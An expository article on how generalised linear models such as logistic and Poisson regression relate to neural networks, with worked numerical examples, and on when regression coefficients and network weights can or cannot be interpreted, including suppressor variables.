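# Classical statistical models as special cases of neural networks, and what remains of coefficient interpretation

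## Regression models and neural networks in one notation

A regression model is a formula that predicts one quantity, the response, from other quantities, the inputs. Each input has a coefficient, a number that gives the direction and strength of its effect on the prediction. An epidemiologist might use a patient's age and smoking habit to predict whether the patient will return to hospital, then read the coefficients to see how each one affects the prediction. A neural network is also a formula that predicts a response from inputs, but it consists of many weighted sums arranged in layers, and people usually choose it because it predicts well. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no responses, is also a simple neural network, one with no inner layers.

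Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write both families as one equation, E[Y | x] = f(x). Here E[Y | x] is the expected value of the response Y, its average over many cases that share the inputs x, and f is a function of those inputs. Models differ in the functions they allow. The same review notes that most research on neural networks took place outside statistics. The two fields ended up with separate vocabularies for much of the same mathematics, though a few statisticians were already pointing out the parallels in 1994.

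### Generalised linear models

Ordinary linear regression takes f to be a weighted sum of the inputs. This sum can take any value, so the model can predict impossible values when the response is a probability or a count. Statisticians had already developed separate methods for several such cases when Nelder and Wedderburn (1972), in *Generalized linear models*, showed that one class of models covers them and one algorithm fits them all. A generalised linear model (GLM) has three parts: a distribution, a linear predictor and a link function.

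The distribution describes how responses scatter around their expected value, μ. It belongs to the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution for measurements, the binomial for yes-or-no outcomes and the Poisson for counts.

The linear predictor, written η, is the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the intercept β₀:

η = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each βⱼ is the coefficient of the input xⱼ.

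The link function g joins the other two parts by the equation g(μ) = η. Its inverse runs the other way and turns the linear predictor into a prediction, μ = g⁻¹(η). (Anyone who goes back to the 1972 paper should know that its symbols differ: z is the response there, Y is the linear predictor, and the "linking function" runs from the predictor to a parameter of the distribution.)

An analyst has some freedom in choosing the link, but each distribution has a natural one, the canonical link, which is the function of the mean that multiplies y when the probability is written as an exponential. The Poisson probability of a count y with mean μ is μ^y exp(−μ)/y!, which equals exp(y log μ − μ − log y!), so the canonical link for counts is the logarithm. For a single yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the exponential form is exp(y log[p/(1−p)] + log[1−p]), and the multiplier of y is the log-odds,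 log[p/(1−p)]. This function is the logit link, and with it the GLM is logistic regression. Probit analysis, which toxicologists used for dose-response data long before 1972, instead pairs the binomial distribution with a link derived from the normal curve.

A small invented example shows how little changes from one model to the next. Let x₁ be the number of decades by which a patient is older than 50, let x₂ be 1 for a smoker and 0 for anyone else, and let η = −1 + 0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂. For a smoker of 70, η = −1 + 1 + 0.8 = 0.8. What that 0.8 predicts depends on the distribution and the link:

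| Model | Distribution | Link g(μ) | Inverse link | Prediction at η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | normal | μ | η | a measurement of 0.8 |
| Logistic regression | binomial | log[μ/(1−μ)] | 1/(1 + exp(−η)) | a probability of 0.69 |
| Poisson regression | Poisson | log μ | exp(η) | 2.23 events |

The link function transforms the expected response rather than the individual responses. Rodríguez states this explicitly in *Generalized Linear Model Theory* because it is easy to miss. Suppose two patients with identical inputs made 1 and 9 visits. Their mean is 5, and a Poisson regression works with log 5. Averaging the logarithms of the counts instead gives (0 + 2.197)/2 = 1.099, or log 3. The two procedures fit different models, and the second fails if any patient has no visits, because zero has no logarithm.

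### Interactions

In the formula for η above, one more decade of age adds 0.5 whether or not the patient smokes. If age matters more for smokers, the model needs an interaction, which means that one input's effect depends on the value of another. In a GLM, the analyst adds the interaction by hand as an extra input equal to the product of two others, so η is still a weighted sum.

Nelder and Wedderburn give an early example, using a table of 223 boys sorted by five age groups and four ratings for disturbed dreams. They treated the number of boys in each cell as a Poisson count and gave every age group and every rating its own term. That model fitted poorly, with a deviance (a measure of misfit that is zero for a perfect fit) of 32.46 on 12 degrees of freedom. They then added one input, the product of an age score and the dream rating. Its estimated coefficient was −0.205, and the deviance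 fell to 14.08 on 11 degrees of freedom, about what chance alone would produce.

The coefficient −0.205 can be checked against the table. In the youngest group, seven boys had the highest rating and seven the lowest, a ratio of 1. In the oldest group, the numbers were 3 and 32, a ratio of 0.094. The groups are four age steps apart and the ratings three steps apart, so the model multiplies the ratio by exp(−0.205 × 4 × 3), which is 0.085. One coefficient therefore describes fairly well how dream ratings fall with age, but only because the modeller included the product of age and rating.

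### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network alternates two operations. It takes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a fixed function, treats the results as new inputs, and repeats. Doohan and colleagues write a network with L rounds as

f(x) = a_L(b_L + W_L a_{L−1}( … a₁(b₁ + W₁x) … ))

Each W is a table of weights, which multiply the values arriving along each connection. Each b is a list of biases, the constants added to the weighted sums, and each a is an activation function. A hidden layer consists of computed quantities, called hidden units, between the inputs and the output. According to lecture notes at Columbia University, they are called hidden because nobody specifies in advance what they should compute, so this must be learned in training.

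Most of these terms have a counterpart in statistics, and Loe, Murray and Wu (2026) translate them for statisticians in *Neural Networks as Linear Regression*. An input is a covariate, a bias is an intercept (unrelated to the bias of an estimator), and an activation function acts as an inverse link. They also equate weights with regression slopes, which is correct when the weighted sum feeds the output directly but doubtful further inside a network. It is therefore safer to keep "coefficient" for a number that multiplies an input in a linear predictor, and "weight" for a parameter on any connection. Usage is loose, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that "weights" often includes the biases too.

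Authors also count layers differently, even when the formula is identical. A network with one hidden layer may be called a one-layer, two-layer or three-layer network, depending on whether the author counts the inputs and the output. Loe and colleagues draw linear regression as a hidden layer with one node. Under the definition above, it has no hidden layer, because nothing lies between the inputs and the output. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) counts the same model as a network of depth one and identifies it with a GLM.

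Two activation functions matter most for hidden layers. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The *Multilayer Perceptrons* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes it as the most popular choice, partly because its slope is always 0 or 1, which makes training easier. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (exp(z) − exp(−z))/(exp(z) + exp(−z)), maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Its use is an older practice, and *Modern strategies for time series regression* (2020) associates it with networks that have a single hidden layer.

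### A network small enough to compute by hand

With two inputs, two hidden units and one output, the whole network fits on three lines:

h₁ = a(b₁ + w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂)

h₂ = a(b₂ + w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂)

output = c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

The network has nine parameters, while a GLM on the same two inputs has three. Suppose the activation is ReLU, all four weights w equal 1, and b₁ = 0, b₂ = −1, v₁ = 1, v₂ = −2 and c = 0. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the two sums are 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, the sums are 0 and −1. ReLU changes the −1 to 0, and the output is again 0.

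| x₁ | x₂ | Sums | h₁, h₂ with ReLU | Output with ReLU | Output with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | −0.56 |

With ReLU, the output is 1 exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0. This is the "exclusive or" function, XOR, a standard teaching example. Kang, in *Deep feedforward networks*, uses it to motivate a hidden layer of two ReLU units, because no linear model can reproduce it. A linear predictor would need β₀ = 0 to match the first row and β₁ = β₂ = 1 to match the next two, but it would then give 2 instead of 0 in the last row.

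A statistician can fix the linear model by adding a product term, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives all four values. The network contains no product of inputs and instead produces the interaction from weighted sums and an activation function that bends at zero. In general, a regression has only the interactions that someone wrote in, while a fully connected network of sufficient size in effect allows every possible interaction, as Doohan and colleagues put it.

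This nonlinearity comes entirely from the activation function. Without it, each hidden unit passes on its sum, and the output becomes (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − x₁ − x₂, an ordinary linear predictor with three coefficients. Adding more layers would not change this, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. The tanh column shows that the same nine numbers describe a quite different function when the activation changes, so a table of weights means little unless the activation is also given.

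Fitting a model means searching for the parameter values that best match the data. Nelder and Wedderburn's algorithm for GLMs does this by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems. Networks are usually fitted by some form of gradient descent. This method starts from initial parameter values, then repeatedly computes the predictions and their error, works out how the error would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

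A hidden layer can improve accuracy a little or a lot, depending on the data. On a standard dataset of small clothing images in ten categories, Dive into Deep Learning reports about 84% accuracy for multinomial logistic regression and about 87% for a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, so the network makes roughly a fifth fewer errors.

### What it means to interpret a model

Interpreting a fitted model means using its parameters to explain how the prediction depends on each input. This takes very little effort with a GLM. In the usual interpretation, the sign of a coefficient gives the direction of an input's effect on the response, and its size gives the strength (Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues, 2026, *LiD-GLM*). This interpretation holds only under certain conditions, but it requires nothing beyond the fitted formula.

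Explaining a prediction afterwards with a separate tool is a different activity, usually called post-hoc explanation. Interpretability and explainability have no agreed formal definitions, as *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) acknowledges. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) offers a workable distinction, in which interpretability is a passive property of the model and explainability is an active property of a method that someone applies to it. A common post-hoc method is to fit a simple surrogate, such as a small linear model, to the outputs of a complicated model and then interpret the surrogate.

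A linear surrogate for the XOR network is misleading. The least-squares fit to the network's four outputs is a constant 0.5, with both slopes zero. Someone who read only the surrogate would conclude that neither input matters, when together they determine the output completely. A better tool would avoid this mistake, and post-hoc methods are often the only practical option for a large network. But they only approximate the model, and the quality of the approximation has to be checked each time.

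A simple-looking formula does not by itself make a model interpretable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, repeats a caution from Jacovi and Goldberg that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has verified it. The formula of the nine-parameter network is fully visible, and a short calculation shows that raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output when x₂ is 0 and subtracts 1 when x₂ is 1. But no single parameter of the network gives this information, whereas the regression with a product term gives it in two coefficients, 1 on x₁ and −2 on the product.

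So we can interpret the simplest network directly from its parameters, but a network with just two hidden units already takes some work to interpret. How much of this interpretability does each added piece of structure remove?

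## In what sense a classical model is a special case of a network

A network with no hidden layer keeps the full coefficient interpretation, because it is a regression. If the inputs connect directly to one output with a sigmoid activation, the formula is that of logistic regression, and the usual training objective is the one statisticians use. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (Fokoué, 2025) calls a GLM "structurally identical" to a single-layer network, which is easy to prove. People often say that classical models are also special cases of networks with hidden layers. That is sometimes exactly true and sometimes only approximately true, and in one case the network is a special case of the classical model.

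### The proof for logistic regression

The sigmoid is the function σ(η) = 1/(1 + exp(−η)). A network with a sigmoid output and no hidden layer computes

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)

Logistic regression sets the log-odds equal to the linear predictor, log[p/(1−p)] = η. Exponentiating gives p/(1−p) = exp(η), and solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + exp(−η)). This is the output of a single sigmoid unit with bias b = β₀ and weights wⱼ = βⱼ.

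Two models with one formula can still end up with different parameters if people fit them by different criteria. Statisticians fit logistic regression by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. For a case with outcome y, either 1 or 0, the model assigns the observed outcome a probability of p^y(1−p)^(1−y). The probabilities of independent cases multiply, so the logarithm of the product is a sum, and the negative of that sum is

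L = −Σ [y log p + (1−y) log(1−p)]

In machine learning this quantity is the cross-entropy loss, and training a classifier means making it small. Whoever minimises L also maximises the likelihood.

The gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each parameter, is also simple. Written in terms of η, the loss for one case is log(1 + exp(η)) − yη, and its derivative with respect to η is p − y, the prediction minus the outcome. Raising βⱼ by one unit raises η by xⱼ. Summing over the cases gives

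∂L/∂βⱼ = Σ (p − y)xⱼ

The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values at which all these sums are zero, and gradient descent comes to rest at the same values.

The invented hospital model, with η = −1 + 0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂, gives the smoker of 70 a probability of 0.69 of returning to hospital. If this patient did return, then y = 1, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and the error p − y is −0.31. The gradient is therefore −0.31 for the intercept, −0.31 × 2 = −0.62 for age and −0.31 for smoking. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient moves the three parameters to −0.969, 0.562 and 0.831, and raises the predicted probability to 0.73.

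### Other distributions, other models

The argument works for every GLM. *Bayesian Deep Net GLM and GLMM* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) uses the general form of an exponential-family distribution, which in slightly simpler notation is exp[(yθ − A(θ))/φ + c(y, φ)]. Here θ is the parameter that multiplies y, φ measures spread, and A is a function specific to the distribution, whose derivative is the mean μ. Under the canonical link, θ equals η. The loss for one case is then [A(η) − yη]/φ plus a term without the coefficients, and the gradient over all cases is Σ(μ − y)xⱼ/φ. For yes-or-no outcomes, A(η) is log(1 + exp(η)), which gives the result above. For counts it is exp(η), and for normally distributed measurements it is η²/2.

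A model with a non-canonical link, such as the probit, still has the same formula and likelihood as a network, but the chain rule adds a factor to each term of the gradient.

To turn a GLM into a network, one uses the inverse link as the output activation and the negative log-likelihood as the loss. The loss is easy to get wrong. kindling's *Special Cases*, a tutorial for an R package that trains networks, presents a network with no hidden layer as equivalent to ordinary least squares, but its example code sets the loss to absolute error. Minimizing squared error estimates the mean, while minimizing absolute error estimates the median. With no inputs and three responses of 1, 2 and 9, least squares predicts 4, while the tutorial's loss would give 2.

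The table extends the comparison to some models outside the GLM family.

| Classical model | Hidden layer of the matching network | Output activation | Loss for one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | none | identity | (y − μ)² |
| Logistic regression | none | sigmoid | −y log p − (1−y) log(1−p) |
| Multinomial logistic regression | none, with one output per category | softmax | −log of the observed category's probability |
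| Poisson regression | none | exponential | μ − y log μ |
| Additive model | a separate sub-network for each input | inverse link | that of the matching GLM |
| Projection pursuit regression | one, with an estimated activation curve for each unit | identity | (y − μ)² |
| Principal components | one, linear and narrower than the input | identity | squared distance from output to input |

Softmax turns several linear predictors ηₖ, or scores, into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing each exp(ηₖ) by the sum of these exponentials. (A similar table in the blog post *A Statistical View of Deep Learning (I)* (2015) leaves out the exponentials.) Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 5, 4 and 3, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Statistical software usually removes this ambiguity by fixing one category's score at zero.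 A softmax network usually doesn't fix any score, so its parameters need not be unique even without a hidden layer.

An additive model replaces each term βⱼxⱼ of a linear model with a function of xⱼ. Projection pursuit regression also adds up functions, but each takes a weighted sum of the inputs, and the fitting procedure estimates its shape. A standard network with one hidden layer of M units is a projection pursuit model with M terms in which every function has the same fixed shape, such as a ReLU, so here the network is a special case of the classical model, the reverse of the usual claim. Projection pursuit regression is a special case of a network only if the network also learns the shapes of its activation functions.

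Principal component analysis summarises many inputs by a few weighted sums that preserve as much of their variance as possible. The matching network is a linear autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its inputs after passing them through a narrower layer. For two centred inputs with equal variance and a positive correlation, the best single summary is proportional to x₁ + x₂. A network can compute h = x₁ + x₂ and output h/2 twice, which turns the case (1, 3) into (2, 2). It can also compute h = 10(x₁ + x₂) and output h/20 twice. Both networks give the same reconstruction as principal component analysis, so the scale of the weights is arbitrary. With several components, the autoencoder finds the same subspace, but each of its hidden units may be a mixture of the components.

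### Whether a network with a hidden layer contains the linear model

One model is a special case of another if some setting of the second model's parameters reproduces it exactly. Linear regression is a special case of a network with ReLU units, because every number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Two hidden units are enough for any number of inputs. Let h₁ = ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂), let h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ − 0.8x₂), and let the output be −1 + h₁ − h₂. For the smoker of 70, this is −1 + 1.8 − 0 = 0.8, as before. For a non-smoker of 30, with x₁ = −2, it is −1 + 0 − 1 = −2, which the regression formula also gives. Because h₁ and h₂ are never negative, further ReLU layers can pass them along unchanged, so deep ReLU networks also contain the linear model.

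A layer of sigmoid units does not contain the linear model as a special case. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so any finite weighted sum of the outputs is bounded, but a sloping line is unbounded. Restricting the inputs to a finite range does not change this conclusion, because a weighted sum of sigmoids that matched a line exactly over any interval would have to match it everywhere.

Such a layer can still approximate a linear model as closely as one likes. The hyperbolic tangent, a rescaled sigmoid, is nearly straight around zero, so tanh(εx)/ε is close to x when ε is small. At x = 2, ε = 0.1 gives 1.974 and ε = 0.01 gives 1.9997. At x = 20, ε = 0.1 gives only 9.64. The linear model is therefore a limit of these networks, in which the first weight shrinks towards zero while the second grows without bound. Adding direct connections from the inputs to the output makes the linear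 model an exact special case again, because the hidden units' output weights can then be zero.

Without its ReLUs, the exclusive-or network reduced to a single linear predictor, and the same happens to any stack of linear layers. Two of them compute

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

and the product W₂W₁ is a single table of coefficients. Suppose one hidden unit computes x₁ + 2x₂, another computes 3x₁ − x₂, and the output is twice the first plus the second. This is 5x₁ + 3x₂. Six weights have collapsed into two coefficients, and many other sets of six weights would give the same two.

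Collapsing linear layers into one can restrict the coefficients. If three inputs pass through one linear hidden unit to three outputs, the nine resulting coefficients come from only six weights, and all three outputs must be multiples of the same weighted sum of the inputs. Statisticians call this reduced-rank regression.

Cheng, Khomtchouk and colleagues (2018) go further and claim that neural networks are "essentially polynomial regression models". This is literally true if the activation function squares its argument, in which case each added layer can double the degree of the polynomial. It is not literally true of ReLU networks, because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero and no polynomial has one. Polynomials can closely approximate a ReLU network over a bounded range, but they can do the same for any continuous function, so approximation is not enough to show that two kinds of model are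 the same.

### Exclusive-or as a logistic regression

The earlier example of exclusive-or used a numerical output. Logistic regression also fails on exclusive-or, even though it only has to put the probability above one half in two of the four cases and below one half in the other two. The linear predictor would have to be negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is impossible because the first two values and the other two have the same sum, 2β₀ + β₁ + β₂, which would have to be both negative and positive.

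Logistic regression fitted to the four cases sets every coefficient to zero and predicts 0.5 for each one. With the product x₁x₂ as a third input, the predictor −5 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 20x₁x₂ takes the values −5, 5, 5 and −5, which gives predicted probabilities of 0.007 for the two cases labelled 0 and 0.993 for the two labelled 1.

Each doubling of all four numbers would improve the fit further, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution on noiseless data like these. If the exclusive-or rule instead holds in nine cases out of ten at each point, the estimates are finite, at −2.2 for the intercept, 4.4 for each input and −8.8 for the product.

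The hidden units of the earlier ReLU network, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), can replace the product term. A logistic regression on h₁ and h₂ with the predictor −5 + 10h₁ − 20h₂ gives the same four values as the regression with the product.

### The converse: networks as GLMs on learned features

This holds for any network that ends in a weighted sum followed by an inverse link. Tran and colleagues write it as

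g(E[Y | x]) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₘzₘ

where the z's are the outputs of the last hidden layer, or learned features. In a conventional GLM the analyst chooses any transformations of the inputs beforehand. In what Tran and colleagues call DeepGLM, the earlier layers supply them, and training estimates those layers together with the β's. Carpenter (2025), in *It's all neural nets to me*, describes the same structure as replacing the linear predictor with a network and leaving the rest of the model alone. A normal response, a yes-or-no response and a count each keep the distribution and link they had before. For an image classifier, the inputs are colour intensities, 786,432 of them for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, and the response is a category with softmax probabilities.

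With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer is a GLM in every respect, and standard software can fit it. If training also adjusts the earlier layers, the predictor is no longer linear in all the unknown parameters, which a GLM requires it to be. Tran and colleagues warn that their model can be hard to interpret. How far the β's can be interpreted depends on what is known about the features they multiply.

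The 2015 blog post goes further and treats every layer as a GLM, describing deep networks as "recursive GLMs". The arithmetic matches, since each layer takes weighted sums and transforms them. But a hidden unit has no observed response and no distribution, so its output is not the expected value of anything in the data. ReLU also has no inverse, because it sends every negative number to zero, so it cannot be the inverse of a link function. The blog post pairs ReLU with the Tobit model, which statisticians use for measurements cut off at zero, but this match is loose too. A Tobit model adds noise before the cut-off, so when η = 0 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the mean response is 0.40, while ReLU(0) is 0.

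### Shared functions, different fitting

Even when a classical model and a network have the same formula and loss, they can differ in practice. In logistic regression the second derivatives of the loss are Σ p(1−p)xⱼxₗ, which makes the loss convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The minimum is also unique unless one input is a weighted sum of the others, or the inputs separate the outcomes perfectly, as in the noiseless exclusive-or data.

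The same second derivatives give standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. If 30 of 100 patients return to hospital and the model has only an intercept, the estimate is log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The second derivative is 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21, so the standard error is 1/√21 = 0.22. A network with no hidden layer has the same estimate and standard error if training continues until the loss stops falling, although network software does not usually print the standard error.

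Training often stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Starting from zero and taking steps of size 1 on the average loss, gradient descent moves the intercept to −0.20, −0.35 and then −0.46. Stopping there gives a predicted return rate of 39% instead of 30%. With one parameter, stopping early only worsens the fit, but with thousands it can keep a model from fitting noise. Carpenter notes that early stopping often has the same effect as the explicit penalty statisticians put on large parameters. An analyst comparing the two kinds of software should therefore check when training stopped before concluding that the models differ.

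Adding a hidden layer makes the loss non-convex in the weights, even if the layer is linear. Suppose the response is 1 when the input is 1, and the network predicts v × w × input. If we treat the model as a regression with the single coefficient β = vw, the loss (1 − β)² has one minimum, at β = 1. In terms of v and w, the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of 1. The gradient is zero at that point, so gradient descent starting there never moves.

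*Neural nets vs. regression models* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that the posterior distribution for a larger network, which shows how plausible each set of parameters is given the data, generally has many separate peaks. Nobody can explore all of them, so people use approximate methods and judge the result by its predictions. The post also calls neural networks a special case of statistical models. This is consistent with the usual description of GLMs as a special case of neural networks, because networks are themselves one family of statistical models.

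Standard errors for individual parameters then have no simple formula. Carpenter suggests the bootstrap, which means refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data to see how much the results vary. A reader replied under his blog post, *Generalized linear neural network models* (2025), that this is infeasible for models that take hours or weeks to train. If one fit takes a day, a thousand fits take nearly three years on the same machine.

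### An old comparison and a standing objection

Statisticians and computer scientists have compared neural networks with classical statistical models since at least the 1980s. White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, started from the premise that the procedures for training networks are "inherently statistical techniques". Cheng and Titterington (1994), in *Neural Networks*, reviewed the field for statisticians and connected layered networks with regression and discriminant analysis. Sarle (1994), in *Neural Networks and Statistical Models*, called the most common networks "nothing more than nonlinear regression and discriminant models" and said that standard statistical software could fit them, often much faster than the usual training methods.

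The advice about software is outdated, since it suited networks with at most a few thousand units running on ordinary PCs. Carpenter reports that general-purpose optimisers tend to find poor solutions for modern networks, while stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters from small random batches of data, somehow avoids them.

Bienenstock and Geman (1994), in *Comment*, a response to Cheng and Titterington's review, also called a two-layer network just a particular nonlinear regression model. They added that unconstrained object recognition would need representations that barely change with pose and lighting, and that learning these from examples was nearly impossible with realistic training sets. Image classifiers have since learned useful representations from very large sets of examples. Bienenstock and Geman were right that the network is a regression model, but that description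 doesn't show how much its hidden layers can learn.

More recent writers apply the term "GLM" to networks more broadly and less exactly. Fokoué describes a deep network as a "deep, hierarchical GLM". Simeone (2018), however, uses the term more strictly in *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* and follows his section on GLMs with one called "Beyond GLM".

The standing objection is that this relationship is only formal, because classical modelling and work with neural networks share a formula but differ in almost everything else. Leo Breiman, commenting on the same 1994 review, observed that people first ask a statistician analysing data about the data model, but ask someone who works with neural networks about accuracy. A critic under Carpenter's post raised a modern version of the objection, arguing that large networks have far more parameters than the data can determine,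 that training in small batches itself affects which solution emerges, and that Bayesian methods for networks are limited by theoretical obstacles as well as slow computers.

Carpenter conceded most of this, replying that he had been "glossing over a world of differences" to bring out the similarity in structure. His own example supports both sides. He wrote a logistic network with two hidden layers in Stan, a language for Bayesian models, and the line of code that relates the network's output to the observed outcomes is the same as in a logistic regression. But he doubted that Stan's algorithms could fit the network.

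The shared structure helps the modeller choose a loss that suits the response. Suppose a network predicts 1 visit for a patient who makes 4, and 100 visits for a clinic that receives 103. The squared error is 9 in both cases. Under a Poisson model, the deviance is 5.1 for the patient and 0.09 for the clinic, because a miss of 3 is much larger relative to a mean of 1 than to a mean of 100. This reasoning concerns only the response and its expected value, so it applies to a GLM and to a network with fifty layers.

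The critics are right that classical models and deep networks differ in how their parameters can be interpreted. In the same exchange, Carpenter wrote that a GLM coefficient is the derivative of the linear predictor with respect to its input, and that a deep network's parameters have no natural interpretation of this kind.

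## What a coefficient says, and when it misleads

In a GLM, the coefficient βⱼ is the change in the linear predictor η when the input xⱼ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. This is always true of the fitted model, because raising xⱼ by one adds βⱼ to the weighted sum and changes no other term. But people usually want to know more, such as which inputs are related to the response, or what would happen if somebody changed one of them. A coefficient can mislead them on both points even when the model has no hidden layer.

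### From the linear predictor to the prediction

In linear regression, η is the prediction, so βⱼ is also the change in the prediction. In logistic regression, βⱼ is a change in the log-odds. Adding βⱼ to the log-odds multiplies the odds, p/(1−p), by exp(βⱼ).

Suppose β = 0.7, so that one more unit of the input multiplies the odds by exp(0.7) = 2.01. A patient with a probability of 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 2.01, so the new probability is 2.01/3.01 = 0.67. A patient with a probability of 0.05 has odds of 0.053, which become 0.106, so the new probability is 0.106/1.106 = 0.096. The same coefficient adds 17 percentage points for the first patient and fewer than 5 for the second. Doubling the odds nearly doubles the probability only when the probability is small.

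The size of a coefficient also depends on the unit of its input. In the invented hospital model, η = −1 + 0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂, the coefficient of age is 0.5 because x₁ is age in decades. If x₁ were age in years, the coefficient would be 0.05, and age might look trivial next to smoking at 0.8. The predictions would be identical, and thirty additional years of age would still add 1.5 to η.

### Five properties of a coefficient

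Coefficients are convenient because, in a plain GLM, they have five properties. A regression can lose each of them without becoming a network.

| Property | In the hospital model | How a regression can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| One number per input | Age has the single coefficient 0.5 | An input with several categories needs several coefficients |
| The same for all cases | A decade adds 0.5 to η at 40 and at 80 | With a squared term, the effect of a decade depends on the starting age |
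| Free of interactions | A decade adds 0.5 for smokers and non-smokers | A product of age and smoking gives the two groups different slopes |
| Identifiable | No other coefficients give every patient the same probability | If one input is an exact multiple of another, many pairs of coefficients fit equally well |
| Estimable with a standard error | The curvature of the loss shows how precise the estimate 0.5 is | If the inputs separate the outcomes perfectly, no finite estimate exists |

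An interaction always makes a variable's effect differ between cases, but the effect can also differ without one. If we add 0.1x₁² to the hospital model, aging from 50 to 60 adds 0.6 to η and aging from 70 to 80 adds 1.0, for both smokers and non-smokers.

### An input with a coefficient but no information

A coefficient can have all five properties and still give a false impression of the data. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example from brain recording. One sensor picks up a brain signal s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance:

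x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best predictor of s is x₁ − x₂, which recovers it exactly. The coefficients are 1 and −1, so the two sensors look equally important, although x₂ has no relation to the signal. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. For example, if s and d are independent with variances of 1 and 4, x₁ alone explains 20% of the variance of s, x₂ alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it.

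The coefficient −1 correctly gives the change in s when x₂ rises by one and x₁ stays fixed. If x₁ is 5, for example, s is 2 when x₂ is 3 and 1 when x₂ is 4. But it would be a mistake to infer that the second sensor picks up the signal.

A suppressor can even have the larger coefficient. In another of their examples, the average of x₁ differs between two brain states and the average of x₂ does not, but the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The correlation with the brain state is 0.83 for x₁, 0.04 for x₂ and 0.92 for the best weighted sum, which gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general formula for problems of this kind:

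w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂

Here c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise, so the weight of x₂ depends entirely on the noise. In the example, c is −0.77 and s₁/s₂ is 2.6, which gives the ratio of 2.

### Patterns instead of weights

Haufe and colleagues propose to turn the model round. A regression expresses the predicted signal ŝ as a weighted sum of the inputs. They ask instead how each input depends on ŝ, and write

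xⱼ = aⱼŝ + εⱼ

where all variables have mean zero and the remainder εⱼ is uncorrelated with ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes the remainder and leaves Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) = aⱼVar(ŝ), so

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ)/Var(ŝ)

The numbers aⱼ are called an activation pattern. Because ŝ is a weighted sum of the inputs, Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) is the sum of Cov(xⱼ, xₗ)wₗ over all inputs xₗ. We can therefore compute the pattern from just the weights and the covariances of the inputs. For several signals, the formula is A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹, where W holds the weights, Σₓ the covariances of the inputs, and Σ_ŝ the covariances of the predicted signals.

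With the variances of 1 and 4 above, x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. The pattern is a₁ = 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 for x₁ and a₂ = 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0 for the suppressor, x₂.

The weights show how to combine the inputs to obtain the signal, while the pattern shows which inputs contain the signal and how strongly. An engineer building a device to read a paralysed patient's intentions needs good weights, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because tissue unrelated to the function in question can have a large weight.

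To measure the difference, the same researchers simulated 100 datasets, each with 64 sensors and a known signal pattern. The recovered patterns correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99, while the weights of the linear classifiers correlated with it at only 0.44 to 0.76. A penalty that sets many weights to zero did not solve the problem, because the sparse model still gave large weights to sensors in a corner of the grid where there was no signal.

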